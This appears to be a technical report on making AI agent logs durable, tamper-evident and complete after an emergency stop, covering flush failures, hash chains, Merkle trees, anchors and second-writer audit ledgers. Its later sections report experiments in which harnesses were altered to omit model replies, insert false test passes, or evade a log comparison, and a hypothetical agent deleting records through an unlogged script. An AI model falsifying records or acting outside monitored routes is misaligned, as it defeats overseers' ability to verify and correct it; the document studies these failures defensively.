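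A flush can also fail, and programs handle this badly. In *Can Applications Recover from fsync Failures?*, Rebello, Patel and colleagues (2021, first presented in 2020) tested three Linux file systems (ext4, XFS and Btrfs) by making a single chosen write to the drive fail. All three then marked the unsaved data in memory as saved. A program that retried the flush was told it had succeeded, although the data had not reached the disk. The database PostgreSQL had relied on such retries for 20 years.

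The team then simulated these failures under five widely used data stores: PostgreSQL, SQLite, Redis, LevelDB and LMDB. Each test added or changed one item while one write failed, then checked what the program returned before and after a restart, with the operating system's cache kept or cleared. Redis did not check whether the flush had succeeded and reported success to the user regardless. Other programs reported a failure but later returned the new value, or lost data after reporting success. The programs handled failures with many strategies, but the researchers concluded that "none are sufficient".

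The most worrying result for an audit log is that a failed append on ext4 can leave a block of old bytes in the middle of the file, with intact entries on either side. If each entry takes 500 bytes, one 4-kilobyte block replaces about eight entries. The missing entries are still in memory, so anyone who opens the file sees them until the machine restarts. An investigator who copies the file from the running machine could therefore end up with a different log from one who later copies the disk.

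Some databases have since improved. PostgreSQL now deliberately crashes after a failed flush and rebuilds from its log, and the PostgreSQL wiki's *Fsync Errors* lists similar changes in MySQL and MongoDB. A critic on the OpenLDAP mailing list calls the test of LMDB invalid because LMDB's critical write covers a single page, and the simulator made it fail in a way the critic considers unrealistic. That objection doesn't apply to the findings about the file systems.

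Progress on ext4 has been slower. Its data_err=abort setting is meant to stop further writing after a failure of this kind, but Rebello and colleagues found that it made no difference. Rebello (2020) reported the fault to the kernel's developers in *Mounting EXT4 with data_err=abort does not abort journal*. The developers accepted a series of repairs in March 2025 (*ext4*, 2025). According to the note accompanying the change in the Linux kernel's *ext4* code, fsync still "can sometimes miss errors". In June 2026, Srivastava (2026) reported in *ext4, jbd2* that the standard mode could still print a warning, discard the error and carry on, and proposed another fix.

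A log writer shouldn't retry a failed flush. It can keep each entry in its own memory until a flush succeeds and, after a failure, write the entries again to a different file or drive. The harness should hold back the call until a flush succeeds.

### The loss bound and the cost of flushing

The 50 entries at risk under the original logging scheme are one case of a general bound for a harness that flushes on a timer:

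*entries lost ≤ entries per second × seconds between flushes*

This assumes that flushes succeed and take almost no time. If a flush is slow, its duration counts as part of the interval. The migration agent writes three entries per call, or 30 entries a second, so a five-second timer puts 150 entries at risk, covering 50 calls.

With write-ahead logging, the harness forces the intent and dispatch entries to disk before it sends a call, so a halt can lose only the outcome entries still waiting for the timer. The number of calls with an unknown outcome is then at most the calls in flight plus the outcomes not yet flushed. With three calls in flight and ten outcomes per second, the maximum is 53 for a five-second timer and 13 for a one-second timer. The harness has an identifier on disk for each of these calls.

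Forcing entries to disk slows each call. If a flush takes 5 milliseconds, two forced entries add 10 milliseconds to a call that takes 300. An agent making ten calls a second would keep the disk flushing a tenth of the time, and ten such agents sharing a log would occupy the disk completely. *Group commit* reduces this load by making entries that arrive during one flush wait and share the next. Fifty agents would produce 1,000 forced entries a second, so about five would gather during each flush, and each entry would wait no more than about 10 milliseconds. *Group Commit Self-Clocks* (2026) finds that these batches largely size themselves under heavy load, because more entries arrive during each flush when the log is busier.

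With group commit, unlike with a timer, the harness waits for the shared flush before it sends the request. Sending first and flushing later is faster but opens what *Weakly Durable High-Performance Transactions* (2021) calls a "vulnerability window". PostgreSQL offers a fast mode with such a window. Its documentation, which Shaw cites, warns against using that mode when a program will rely on the record to act on the outside world.

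Xu measured how much record-keeping slows the runtime. On a Linux server, a version that kept no durable records handled 319 operations a second. Saving authorizations and an ordinary log cut this to 163, and the full system, with in-flight records, lookups and sealed evidence, handled 42. On a Windows machine writing to a USB drive, the full system handled 3. The migration agent would run comfortably on the Linux server, but at less than a third of its normal speed on the Windows machine.

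Logging will hardly slow agents that call a model between actions. When Balakrishnan and colleagues had an agent write, compile and run a small program, it spent most of the time waiting for the model, even with the log in a geographically distributed store.

### Three calls in flight

Suppose the migration harness uses all three entries and someone force-kills it at 14:03:07, partway through a batch of 20 calls. The disk holds 20 intent entries, 12 dispatch entries and 9 outcomes. Nine calls finished and eight were never sent. Under the original logging scheme, the file would have had nine lines and no record of the other eleven calls.

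The remaining three had dispatch entries but no outcomes. One was to delete customer 4812 from the old database, another was to write the copy of customer 4812 to the new one, and the last was to email customer 4811 through an outside mail company.

The responders first check that neither database still has an open connection or unfinished transaction from the harness, since either could produce a late change. They then look up the identifiers and find the deletion's in the old database, which means the deletion took effect, but they find none for the copy in the new database. Customer 4812 is therefore in neither database.

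The intent entry for the copy may contain the only surviving version of the record. The harness wrote this entry before the halt, when entries were not yet limited to short fixed fields, so it could include the full record. Because the record contains personal data, the company should keep the full content in a protected store and put only a reference to it in the log.

The email is harder to check. The mail company stores no identifiers, and a 14:05 search of sent messages finds nothing. The message may never have left, it may be in a queue, or the search index may be out of date. The responders should record the outcome as unknown, note the time of the search, and then ask the mail company or the customer.

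### Undoing what the agent did

Restoring customer 4812 means undoing a change, which databases do automatically but agents mostly can't. Balakrishnan and colleagues explain that a database can reverse each kind of change it logs, whereas an agent can run arbitrary code against systems it doesn't control. After a crash, their design has the model read the log, inspect its environment and propose repairs, which must pass the same votes as any other action. This is reasonable after a power failure, but after an emergency stop the model's judgment may be in doubt, so a person or a different system should propose the repairs.

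Some designs hold effects back so that they don't need repair. *Cordon* (2026) groups an agent's tool calls into transactions and stages their effects. In tests on files, it reversed a failed transaction in a median of 4.17 milliseconds. *AtomicFaaS* keeps a catalog that pairs actions with their opposites, such as a payment with a refund, and marks others as safe to delay, such as a confirmation email. If the migration harness had delayed its emails until each batch was complete, the notice to customer 4811 would still have been unsent when the stop came.

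Checkpoints do not cover everything an agent does. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores an agent's context and working environment together, and keeps a memory of the failed attempt for the agent to use. But as Li notes, it treats calls to outside services as irreversible. *ACRFence* surveyed 12 major agent frameworks and found none that guarantees a tool call takes effect exactly once.

*Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (2026) examined public reports on 38 agent harnesses and runtimes in practical use and found none that offers actions to counteract what an agent has done in outside systems. They rely on approvals and sandboxes to prevent harm, and on checkpoints to restore local files. Research on rollback is also thin. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found some form of rollback in only 27 of 435 works.

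A harness can at least record what an undo would require. MCP lets a tool declare that it is destructive, but *Can You Undo It?* (2026) notes that this label doesn't specify which action would reverse the effect, who may perform it, what it costs, or how long it remains possible. The harness can record those details in the intent entry. If the old database keeps deleted records for 30 days, the entry for customer 4812 can include the deadline for restoring the record.

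Responders should log their repairs too. In the method of Mohan and colleagues, the database logs each step of a rollback, so a second crash during the repair does no further damage. Responders who restore customer 4812 by hand should likewise log the intended change beforehand and the outcome afterward, under their own names. Otherwise the next person to examine the database will find a record created after the halt and may conclude that the agent was still running.

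## Tamper-evident logs and the problem of the last entries

The responders can rebuild customer 4812 from the intent entry only if nobody has changed that entry since the harness wrote it. An intruder who had taken over the agent would have a reason to change it, and so would an employee whose bad instruction caused the deletions. A *tamper-evident* log would reveal such changes but not prevent them. The methods for building such logs are decades old. They work well for older entries but are weakest for the newest ones, which an emergency stop is also most likely to lose.

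### Hashes and signatures

A *cryptographic hash function* turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, which Shaw's service uses, produces 32 bytes whether the input is one log line or a whole disk. The same input always gives the same hash. Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash, or to work back from a hash to an input that produces it. An investigator who has an entry's original hash from a safe source can detect a change of even one digit by hashing the entry again and comparing the two hashes.

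A hash doesn't show who computed it, since anyone can hash a forged entry. Only someone with the secret key can produce or check a *message authentication code* (MAC), such as the keyed hashes in Vault's audit log. With a *digital signature*, the writer signs with a private key and anyone can check the result with the matching public key, so an auditor can verify signatures without being able to forge them.

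A valid signature proves only that the keyholder signed those bytes. Zhou (2026), in *CATP*, describes a system that logs each permission given to an agent and later issues a signed receipt for it. Zhou tested the receipt checker on 13 cases. All had valid signatures, but 12 contained a deliberate flaw. The first version accepted five of the flawed cases, including a receipt whose decision contradicted the log entry it referred to, because the software did not compare every copied field. Adding the comparisons fixed all five. A fault in the program that turned commands into log entries was harder to repair. The program joined each command's arguments with spaces, so two different commands could produce the same entry and the same hash, and no later check on the log could tell which command had been given.

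### A chain of five entries

If the harness hashed each entry separately, an intruder could still remove entries or change their order. In a *hash chain*, each hash also covers the one before it:

*hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)*

Here *eᵢ* is entry number *i*, *H* is the hash function, ‖ joins two pieces of data end to end, and *h₀* is a fixed starting value. The last hash therefore depends on every entry and their order. *NovaFabric* (2026), a system for sealing the records of agent runs, traces the idea to Haber and Stornetta's work on time-stamping.

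A toy hash shows how the chain works. Each new hash is the last three digits of the number you get by multiplying the previous hash by 7 and adding the number of the customer the agent deleted. The starting value is 123.

| Entry | Customer deleted | Calculation | Hash | Hash if entry 3 becomes 4850 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4808 | 7 × 123 + 4808 = 5669 | 669 | 669 |
| 2 | 4809 | 7 × 669 + 4809 = 9492 | 492 | 492 |
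| 3 | 4810 | 7 × 492 + 4810 = 8254 | 254 | 294 |
| 4 | 4811 | 7 × 254 + 4811 = 6589 | 589 | 869 |
| 5 | 4812 | 7 × 589 + 4812 = 8935 | 935 | 895 |

Suppose an intruder changes the customer in entry 3 from 4810 to 4850 and leaves the hashes alone. An investigator recomputes the third hash, gets 294, and finds 254 in the file. If the intruder replaces 254 with 294, the mismatch moves to entry 4, whose hash should now be 869. To remove every mismatch, the intruder must recompute every hash from entry 3 onward, which changes the final one from 935 to 895. An investigator who has only the file will then find no error, but one who wrote down 935 beforehand will see that the final hash has changed.

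The toy hash is far too weak for real use. Changing 4810 to 5810, for instance, would leave every hash the same.

If the intruder instead leaves entry 3 alone and cuts off entry 5, which records the deletion of customer 4812, the four remaining hashes (669, 492, 254 and 589) are still correct, so the intruder doesn't have to compute anything. Later entries protect earlier ones, so nothing protects the last entry. *BioFirewall* (2026), a design for screening the work of AI agents that write genomes, states the general rule that "every prefix of a valid chain is itself a valid chain".

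### Keys that change after each entry

An intruder can recompute a plain chain because anyone can compute a hash. A MAC prevents this only until the intruder finds the key, which has to be on the machine that writes the log. Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, solved this problem by destroying each key after one use. They published a journal version as *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (1999). The software tags each hash with the current key and then replaces the key with its own hash:

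*tagᵢ = MAC(kᵢ, hᵢ)*

*kᵢ₊₁ = H(kᵢ)*

A trusted server elsewhere holds the first key and can compute all the others. An intruder who arrives after entry 5 finds only *k₆* and can use it to compute *k₇* and every later key. The intruder cannot reverse the hash to recover *k₅* or any earlier key, and so cannot make a valid tag for an altered entry 3. This property is called *forward integrity*. In *A New Approach to Secure Logging*, Ma and Tsudik credit Bellare and Yee with first defining it for audit logs.

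The newest entry is exposed if the intruder takes control in the short time after the software writes the entry and before it replaces the key. Entries written after the takeover have no protection, because the intruder controls what the machine logs. Schneier and Kelsey also stress that cryptography cannot prevent anyone from deleting entries, and that it can reveal a deletion only if the trusted server eventually receives the log.

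The server should check every tag. An intruder who holds *k₆* can alter entries 3 to 5, recompute their hashes, leave their old tags in place, and add a sixth entry with a valid tag. Ma and Tsudik point out that anyone who checks only the final tag will accept this log.

Changing the key for each entry does not reveal deletions at the end of the log either. Deleting entry 5 also deletes its tag, and the tags of the first four entries remain valid. Ma and Tsudik call this a *truncation attack*. In a running system, the intruder's main difficulty is that the next entry would take position 5 and need *k₅*, which no longer exists. After an emergency stop, nobody expects another entry, so this difficulty disappears.

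Some real logs lack even that safeguard. systemd, which manages services and logs on many Linux machines, can seal its log files with changing keys. According to MITRE's *CVE-2023-31438* (2023), an entry in the public register of software flaws, an attacker could cut a sealed log short and resume sealing, and an integrity check would show no error. The vendor reportedly denied that this was a vulnerability.

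Ma and Tsudik's remedy is to keep one running tag for the whole log instead of a tag for each entry:

*Tᵢ = H(Tᵢ₋₁ ‖ MAC(kᵢ, eᵢ))*

After each entry, the software overwrites the old running tag and erases the entry's MAC. An intruder who deletes the last entry of a five-entry log finds only *T₅* on the machine. The remaining four entries verify only against *T₄*, which the intruder cannot compute without the earlier keys.

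### Why a cut looks like a halt

Suppose someone kills the migration harness while its last 50 entries are still in memory, so the file ends at entry 12,000. In another run, the harness writes all 12,050 entries, and an intruder then deletes the last 50. With an ordinary hash chain, the two files are identical, so an investigator can't tell from the file whether the last entries were deleted or never written.

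Shaw deliberately made a log lose entries without tampering with it. He set the database to confirm each decision before saving it to disk, then crashed it. Across five runs, the log lost seven decisions that clients had already received, at least one in each run, but every hash chain still passed its check. With the normal setting, the same crashes lost nothing.

A running tag makes it harder to hide that entries were removed, but an intruder can blame the missing entries on a crash. *Secure Logging with Security against Adaptive Crash Attack* (Avizheh, Safavi-Naini and Li, 2019) studies an attack that Blass and Noubir described in 2017, in which the intruder tampers with recent entries and then crashes the machine. A genuine crash can also destroy new entries and interrupt an update to the log's tags and keys. Anyone checking the log must therefore tolerate some damage near the end, where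 the intruder can hide tampering. An emergency stop that kills the process by force creates the same excuse, and the intruder may not have to cause the stop.

Avizheh and colleagues add a second key that changes at random intervals, which makes it harder to roll the log back to an earlier state. Their scheme requires a small protected memory that the intruder cannot read until the machine is compromised. They show that without some such protection, a log cannot withstand an intruder who watches it grow before attacking. The scheme still cannot recover entries that a crash has destroyed.

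### Merkle trees

An outside party could settle the log's length by keeping a fingerprint of it. But with a hash chain, proving that an old entry belongs to the log means supplying every later entry or its hash. A *Merkle tree* makes the proof much shorter. The software hashes each entry, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and continues until one hash remains, called the *root*. If *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* are the hashes of four entries, then:

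*root = H(H(a ‖ b) ‖ H(c ‖ d))*

To prove that the third entry is in the log, the log's keeper supplies an *inclusion proof*, which consists of the hashes *d* and *H(a ‖ b)*. The auditor hashes the entry to get *c*, combines it with *d*, combines the result with *H(a ‖ b)*, and compares the answer with the root. Doubling the number of entries adds only one hash to the proof, so a log of 80 million entries needs about 27 hashes. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) reports a 3-kilobyte proof for a log of that size, where a hash chain might need 800 megabytes.

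An auditor can also use the tree to verify that the log has only grown. Suppose the auditor kept the root *R₄* when the log had four entries. The log now has eight entries, and its root *R₈* should equal *H(R₄ ‖ S)*, where *S* summarizes entries 5 to 8. The keeper supplies *S*, and the auditor computes the hash and compares it with *R₈*. If anyone had changed or removed one of the first four entries, nobody could find a value of *S* that made the two match. Crosby and Wallach extend this *consistency proof* to logs of any length.

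Consistency proofs matter because a dishonest keeper can maintain two versions of a log, known as a *fork*. After the migration halt, the company might show its insurer a log in which the agent stopped at 14:03:07 and show a regulator one in which it continued for two more minutes. Both logs can be valid, and neither reader can find a fault without comparing roots with the other. Crosby and Wallach therefore require auditors to exchange the roots they receive, or the keeper to publish them where everyone sees the same ones. If the keeper knows that nobody will audit a particular root, the entries covered by that root aren't tamper-evident.

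The best-known use of these proofs is Certificate Transparency, a set of public logs of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. *Right to History* (2026), a design for agent logs, reports that Certificate Transparency protects billions of certificates. The newest entries are still a problem. Shaw explains that a log's operator first signs a promise to add a certificate within a maximum delay, and auditors discover a broken promise only afterward.

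### Anchors

An *anchor* is a short fingerprint of the log, such as the latest hash in a chain or the root of a tree, deposited with a party that the log's writer does not control. According to *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026), an anchor can show that a record existed in a particular form by a certain time and that nobody has changed it undetected since, but it cannot show that the record was true.

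The anchor should include the number of entries as well as the hash. *Safety Does Not Compose* (2026), which proposes a tamper-evident log for long-running agents, includes the log's length in every checkpoint, so a log shorter than the length in the last checkpoint fails verification. This check does not detect the removal of entries added after that checkpoint.

Zhou tested this on a log of 600 entries with anchors at entries 200 and 400. After a cut to 350 entries, the local check passed, but an auditor holding the second anchor could tell that at least 50 entries were missing. After a cut to 550, the auditor's check passed too, because no anchor covered the last 200 entries.

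The choice of outside party determines what an anchor can prove and to whom.

| Where the fingerprint goes | What it adds | What the proof depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Another machine's log | An intruder has to alter both logs | The two machines not falling to the same intruder |
| A customer or auditor, as a signed message | The recipient can refute a later version | The signing key, and the recipient keeping the message |
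| A timestamp authority | A date from someone outside the dispute | Both sides accepting the authority |
| A public transparency log | Public proofs of inclusion and growth | The log's operator, and people who audit it |
| A public blockchain | Anyone can check without agreeing beforehand on whom to trust | The blockchain staying available, and someone paying its fees |

Schneier and Kelsey describe the first arrangement, in which several machines record each other's current hashes. *NovaFabric* combines methods, sealing each agent run with a signature, a trusted timestamp and a Merkle log.

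For an internal investigation of the migration, a fingerprint stored on a server run by a separate team would probably be enough. If the company expected a dispute with a customer, the two could agree on a timestamp authority in advance. A blockchain is worth its extra cost mainly when the parties have not agreed on anyone to trust.

Entries written since the last anchor arrived are exposed, whichever party holds the anchors. Their number grows with time, as it does between flushes. At the migration agent's 30 entries a second, anchoring once a minute leaves up to 1,800 exposed. An outage lengthens the gap beyond the interval the administrator has set. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a security design for robots controlled by language models, suggests that high-risk systems may anchor after every privileged action, while a low-risk simulator may wait until the end of a mission. The migration could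 similarly anchor before each batch of deletions, once the intent entries are on disk.

### Closing entries, heartbeats and a final anchor

Three additions help investigators tell a log that ended in an orderly halt from one that was cut short. The simplest is a *closing entry*, which marks the deliberate end of the log. In Schneier and Kelsey's design, the software writes this entry with the time and then destroys the current key. An intruder who arrives later cannot delete the last entries and write a new closing entry at an earlier position, because the key for that position is gone. The design also has an abnormal closing entry, which gives a reason.

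For an emergency stop, the closing entry should record who or what ordered the halt, when it took effect, how many entries the log contains, and which calls have not finished. Ma and Tsudik note that without a closing entry, nobody can tell whether the log ended normally or an attacker prevented further logging. A forced kill or power cut leaves no time to write one, so a missing closing entry is normal in those cases, though it is suspicious after an orderly shutdown.

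*Heartbeats*, which are entries that the log writer adds at a fixed rate even when nothing else happens, help reveal missing entries when a log has no closing entry. For example, the log writer might add one every second. If the last heartbeat is timed 14:03:07 and the operator's console shows that the stop took effect at 14:03:40, about 33 heartbeats are missing. Either logging failed about half a minute before the stop or someone removed the entries from that period. Without heartbeats, the gap could also mean that the agent was waiting for a reply.

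Ma and Tsudik object that logging at a fixed rate wastes resources, because most events arrive unevenly. That waste was serious for the small devices they had in mind, such as medical implants. The migration agent writes 30 entries a second, so one heartbeat a second adds only about 3%. A larger weakness is that an intruder can delete heartbeats with the other entries and then cause a crash at a convenient moment. The log writer should therefore send each heartbeat to an outside party, with the current hash and entry count. Each heartbeat then serves as an anchor, which shrinks the exposed tail to about 30 entries.

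The third addition is an anchor forced at the halt. After the stop has removed the agent's access to its tools, the log writer saves the closing entry to disk, sends the final hash and entry count to the outside party, and waits for a receipt. To prepare the anchor, Zhou's tool rereads the whole log, which takes about 180 milliseconds plus 20 microseconds per entry, or about 0.9 seconds for 36,000 entries. The message is under 200 bytes however long the log is.

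Network isolation can block even a message that short. Schneier and Kelsey suggest that two people could start a log over a telephone by reading out a hash shortened to 20 digits. Responders could use the same method to close a log, though they should read the full hash because a shortened one is easier to defeat.

A final anchor proves only that nobody has changed the log since the halt. If an intruder deleted the latest entries a second before the halt, the closing entry and the final anchor would cover the shortened log. Regular anchors from before the halt can expose the deletion, but only if they covered some of the deleted entries.

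After a forced kill, an investigator has only the regular anchors to check the log against. If the last anchor covers 12,000 entries and the file has 11,950, at least 50 entries are missing. An intruder may have deleted them, or someone may have restored an old snapshot. If the file has 12,020 entries, it is long enough to match the anchor, but the investigator cannot tell whether it once had more.

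### Agent Flight Recorder

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) measured what each layer of protection adds to an agent's log. It started with a plain log and added structured entries, a hash chain, Merkle trees over batches of 100 events, and finally anchors on a public blockchain. Most of the events came from a program that imitated an agent making eight kinds of tool call.

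To test detection, they tampered with a 10,000-event log at ten positions, eight spread through the log and two at its very end. They edited, deleted, and reordered events, and created forks. The timings in the table come from 30 separate runs for each version.

| Version | Edits and deletions detected | Reordering detected | Forks detected | Median time per event | Bytes per event |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
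| Plain log | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20.3 µs | 272 |
| With structured entries | 0% | 0% | 0% | 6.0 µs | 476 |
| With a hash chain | 90% | 100% | 0% | 48.2 µs | 477 |
| With Merkle batches | 100% | 100% | 0% | 48.8 µs | 512 |
| With anchors | 100% | 100% | 100% | 47.6 µs | 512 |

The chain missed only one of the ten positions, the final event, for the same reason that the toy chain missed the loss of entry 5. The 90% detection rate depends on which positions were chosen, so it does not estimate how often a chain works in practice. Someone who edited a random event in the log would hit the last one only once in 10,000 attempts, but someone hiding the cause of an emergency stop would target the end of the log.

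Merkle batches caught the change to the final event because the 10,000 test events filled exactly 100 batches, so the software had already sealed that event's hash. A real halt will usually happen partway through a batch, leaving up to 99 events that only the chain protects. The log writer should seal the unfinished batch as part of the stop.

The result also assumes that the investigator has the original batch hashes, but an intruder who controls the machine could replace those too. Bindschaedler and colleagues state that detecting a cut made after a compromise requires copies on another machine.

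No version without anchors detected the forks. The team tested anchors by recording one history with them, recording a second that branched off from it, and comparing the second history's batches with the anchors. None of the ten forks matched.

The full system takes a median of about 48 microseconds to record an event, roughly a hundredth of the 5 milliseconds assumed earlier for a forced flush. Making entries tamper-evident therefore takes far less time than making them durable. An event that completes a batch takes longer because the software also builds and signs an anchor. The slowest 1% of events took about 30 milliseconds or more, though a production system could build and sign anchors in the background. When the team replayed 38 events from five real coding tasks, the median was only about 14 microseconds higher than with a plain log.

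More frequent anchors cost more but leave less of the log exposed. At one event a second, a batch of 1,000 leaves about 17 minutes exposed, a batch of 100 leaves 100 seconds, and a batch of 10 leaves 10 seconds. Anchoring 100,000 events on a low-cost network built on top of the Ethereum blockchain would cost about $0.23 in batches of 1,000, $2.30 in batches of 100, and $22.95 in batches of 10. On Ethereum itself, batches of 100 would cost $6,885. These prices combine measurements from a test network with assumed fees. The migration agent would fill a batch of 100 in 3.3 seconds and reach 100,000 events in just under an hour.

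The team did not test cheaper alternatives, such as signed messages and timestamp authorities, so the case for a blockchain rests on reasoning about trust rather than measurements. A company can also deliberately delay its anchors, and nobody will notice unless someone outside the company is watching for them. If the company loses the log and has no copy elsewhere, the anchor proves that a log existed but cannot restore any of its contents.

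Structured entries detected no tampering, but they made the log much easier to search. In a simulated attack through a malicious document, a text search for safety checks returned 79 matches, of which one was relevant. A search of the structured fields returned only the relevant entry. The team wrote both the scenario and the queries, so real investigators may see a smaller improvement.

Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their goals. If the migration agent deletes a customer through a route the recorder does not cover, every hash, tag and anchor will still match, because the log never had an entry for that deletion.

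## Why a complete record needs a second writer

Suppose the migration agent writes a script that connects directly to the old database and deletes 40 customer records. The harness logs the one tool call that ran the script, but not the deletions. The log has *integrity*, because nobody has changed, removed or reordered its entries, but it lacks *completeness*, which requires an entry for every relevant event.

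Financial auditors test whether a company's books are complete by starting from outside records. They take a confirmation from a third party and check that the books contain the matching transaction, as *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) explains. An agent's log usually has no outside record to check it against. A *second writer*, a component outside the harness that keeps its own account of the same run, supplies one.

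### Four emails and three log entries

Zhao uses an invented case to show the problem. A firm's agent emails documents to people outside the firm. Under the firm's policy, a person must first approve a permission that names the recipient and the attachment. The agent logs what it sends, an authorization server logs the permissions, and a mail gateway logs the deliveries. The firm claims that every such email in March 2026 met the policy.

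The agent's log is signed and hash-chained, and it passes every check. It lists three emails, but the gateway's log shows four from the agent's account. An auditor with only the agent's log would have no reason to look for a fourth.

The gateway's log doesn't show who sent the fourth email. The agent may have used a route the gateway doesn't log, the gateway may have failed to record the email, or a person may have used the same account. Zhao therefore calls the email undecidable until another record shows which program sent it.

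An auditor who reads only the agent's log can't determine whether every email the agent sent had permission. Suppose the log lists emails *a* and *b*, both with valid permissions. The agent may have sent only those two, or it may also have sent *c* without permission and left it out. The log is identical either way, so any rule the auditor applies to it gives the same verdict in both cases. A verdict of "true" or "false" would therefore be wrong in one of them, and a rule that never errs has to answer "undecidable".

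The same reasoning applies to any log. One more unlogged violation is always possible, so records that only the audited party writes can never establish that every action complied. Signatures, hash chains and anchors don't help, since they cover the same entries whether or not an unlogged violation occurred.

Disproving such a claim is much easier. In Zhao's case, the agent's log and the gateway's log both show an email to a press address on 6 March. The agent logged a confirmation in its chat window, but the authorization server's log, if complete, shows that nobody had approved a permission. That one email disproves the claim about March, no matter how many other records are missing.

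A harness log that ends at 14:03:07 can't support the claim that the agent did nothing after the stop. If nobody else uses the agent's account, a single deletion request from that account at 14:03:20 in the database's own log would refute the claim. To support it, responders need outside logs that cover every route by which the agent could have acted.

### What the proof assumes

Zhao assumes that the second writer is outside the audited party's control and accurately records everything that passes through it, and that the audited party can't alter those records. Zhao also assumes that the audited party may leave actions out of its own log but never invents any, and that an approval under someone's account came from that person.

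If the audited agent can also invent entries, the impossibility result still holds, because even more histories fit the same log. But the agent's own entries can no longer help refute a claim, so an outside record has to show the violation without them.

An inaccurate second writer does more damage. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) measured an audit ledger that silently lost 9.66% of its records when two programs wrote to it at once, and 31.32% when eight did. At the lower rate, about 97 of 1,000 genuine deletions would be missing from the outside log, and an investigator could think the harness had made them up. If the harness concealed a deletion, there would be roughly a one-in-ten chance that the outside log had lost it too.

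The hardest assumption to check is that every action passes through a second writer. Shaw assumes this in the tests, and quotes a draft internet standard according to which "no check of records can answer" whether every relevant action left a record. An engineer has to examine the system's design instead, to confirm that the agent cannot act without going through the second writer.

### How far readers can trust a harness's own log

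*HEARSAY* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested these ideas on working coding agents. It first searched the source code of 16 agent frameworks for a record that an outsider could check without trusting the program that wrote it. None kept one, though three kept an append-only log of their own. A language model read the code and had to quote a file and line for every verdict. A model from another company repeated the search and also found none. The sample excludes products whose source code isn't public, such as Claude Code.

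The team then added a hash chain to the log of aider, an open-source coding agent, and made aider falsify the log as it ran. In 14 runs, aider left out a reply from the model. In another 14, it added a statement, which the model never made, that every test had passed. The chain verified on all 28 runs because the log was already false when it was hashed.

A log can also lose content when nobody interferes. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, accepts one tool call per reply. If the model sends several, SWE-agent rejects the reply and prompts the model again, but saves neither the reply nor the rejection. It treats some calls with unexpected arguments the same way. In 19 of 28 unmodified runs with the model GPT-5.5, SWE-agent's log lacked at least one call. In total, 37 of 412 calls were missing.

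SWE-agent had blocked nearly all the missing calls, so the gaps hide what the model was trying to do rather than changes to files. If the migration agent had tried to delete 20 customers at once and the harness had blocked it, investigators would want to know. The fault is not typical, however. The team found that 33 of 365 unaltered logs would mislead a reader, and nearly all of those came from SWE-agent.

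Careful reading is a poor substitute for an outside record. Dai and colleagues took 115 logs and removed, changed or added one item in each. They refined the alterations until a strong model that saw both copies side by side picked the altered one 57.5% of the time, not much better than guessing. They then showed single copies to three models and a panel of people.

| Reader | Altered logs flagged | Unaltered logs flagged |
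|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| People, by majority of three | 37% | 10% |

Claude Sonnet 5 was the best at telling altered logs from unaltered ones, but it missed half of the alterations. Its score may be low because the team used the same model to refine the alterations. A newer model might be better at spotting clumsy changes, but an omission can leave no trace. When the team asked Claude Sonnet 5 directly whether aider's logs were faithful, it doubted 7 of the 14 that were missing a reply and 5 of 13 faithful ones.

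The logs were still useful for diagnosis. Given the log, a test result and the final code changes, the three models correctly identified the software fault in 74% to 91% of runs. But they overestimated, by 18 to 55 percentage points, the share of their citations that were supported by something other than the agent's own words.

### Comparing the two accounts

A harness has to call a model and act on files, programs or services. Dai and colleagues put their outside ledger at those two points. A proxy relays all traffic with the model and copies every request and reply. A monitor records each process that starts, each file that changes, and each process's exit code, a number that shows whether it succeeded.

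A script splits the harness's log into separate messages, tool calls and results, and compares them with the ledger. An item found only in the ledger is an omission, and one found only in the log is an invention. A changed item counts as both, because the original is only in the ledger and the new version is only in the log. A short list exempts text that the harness itself may legitimately write.

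For the strictest test, the team fixed these rules before making any of the 84 runs, which used GPT-5.5 in three harnesses. The comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on the 84 unaltered logs. It reported missing calls in 15 of those logs, but SWE-agent had in fact dropped those calls. To check that the rules weren't too lenient, the team also compared 199 unaltered logs with ledgers from the wrong runs, and the script flagged every one. The team later added two more harnesses under the same rules, bringing the total to 116 of 122 alterations found, again with no false alarms.

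Another experiment shows why the ledger needs both points. The team changed a harness to report failed tests as passes, both to the model and in the harness's own log. The model's traffic and the log then contained the same false result, so comparing them could not reveal it. The monitor still had the test's true exit code, and it detected the false result in all 11 runs where there was a failure to hide. It raised no alarm in 14 honest runs.

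The comparison has some gaps:

- A harness can repeat a genuine sentence in a false place. A model that knew the rules tried this 35 times and succeeded every time. A small repair stopped all 50 of its attempts in the next round, but wrongly flagged 2 of 21 unaltered logs from one harness.
- The model's traffic never includes the last tool result of a run, because the harness has no further request to send it in. The monitor has only the exit code, so a harness can rewrite the content of that result undetected.
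- Whoever runs the ledger can rewrite it. The only check on that is a copy elsewhere, and the model's provider may have one. The provider's copies of all 708 model calls in the 84 runs matched the ledger exactly, but for the two harnesses added later it returned only about three-quarters of them.

The tests also covered only coding tasks of up to seven minutes, and one team ran everything. A matching ledger entry proves that the model produced a statement, but not that the statement was true.

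### Choosing where the second writer sits

A company running agents outside a test laboratory has to choose its own observation points, and a convenient one may miss a lot. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) describes an observer that intercepted commands such as deleting or moving a file, but missed the agent's built-in tools for reading and editing files, which don't use the command line. The researchers had to add the agent's own event stream as another source, which restored coverage but came from the program being observed.

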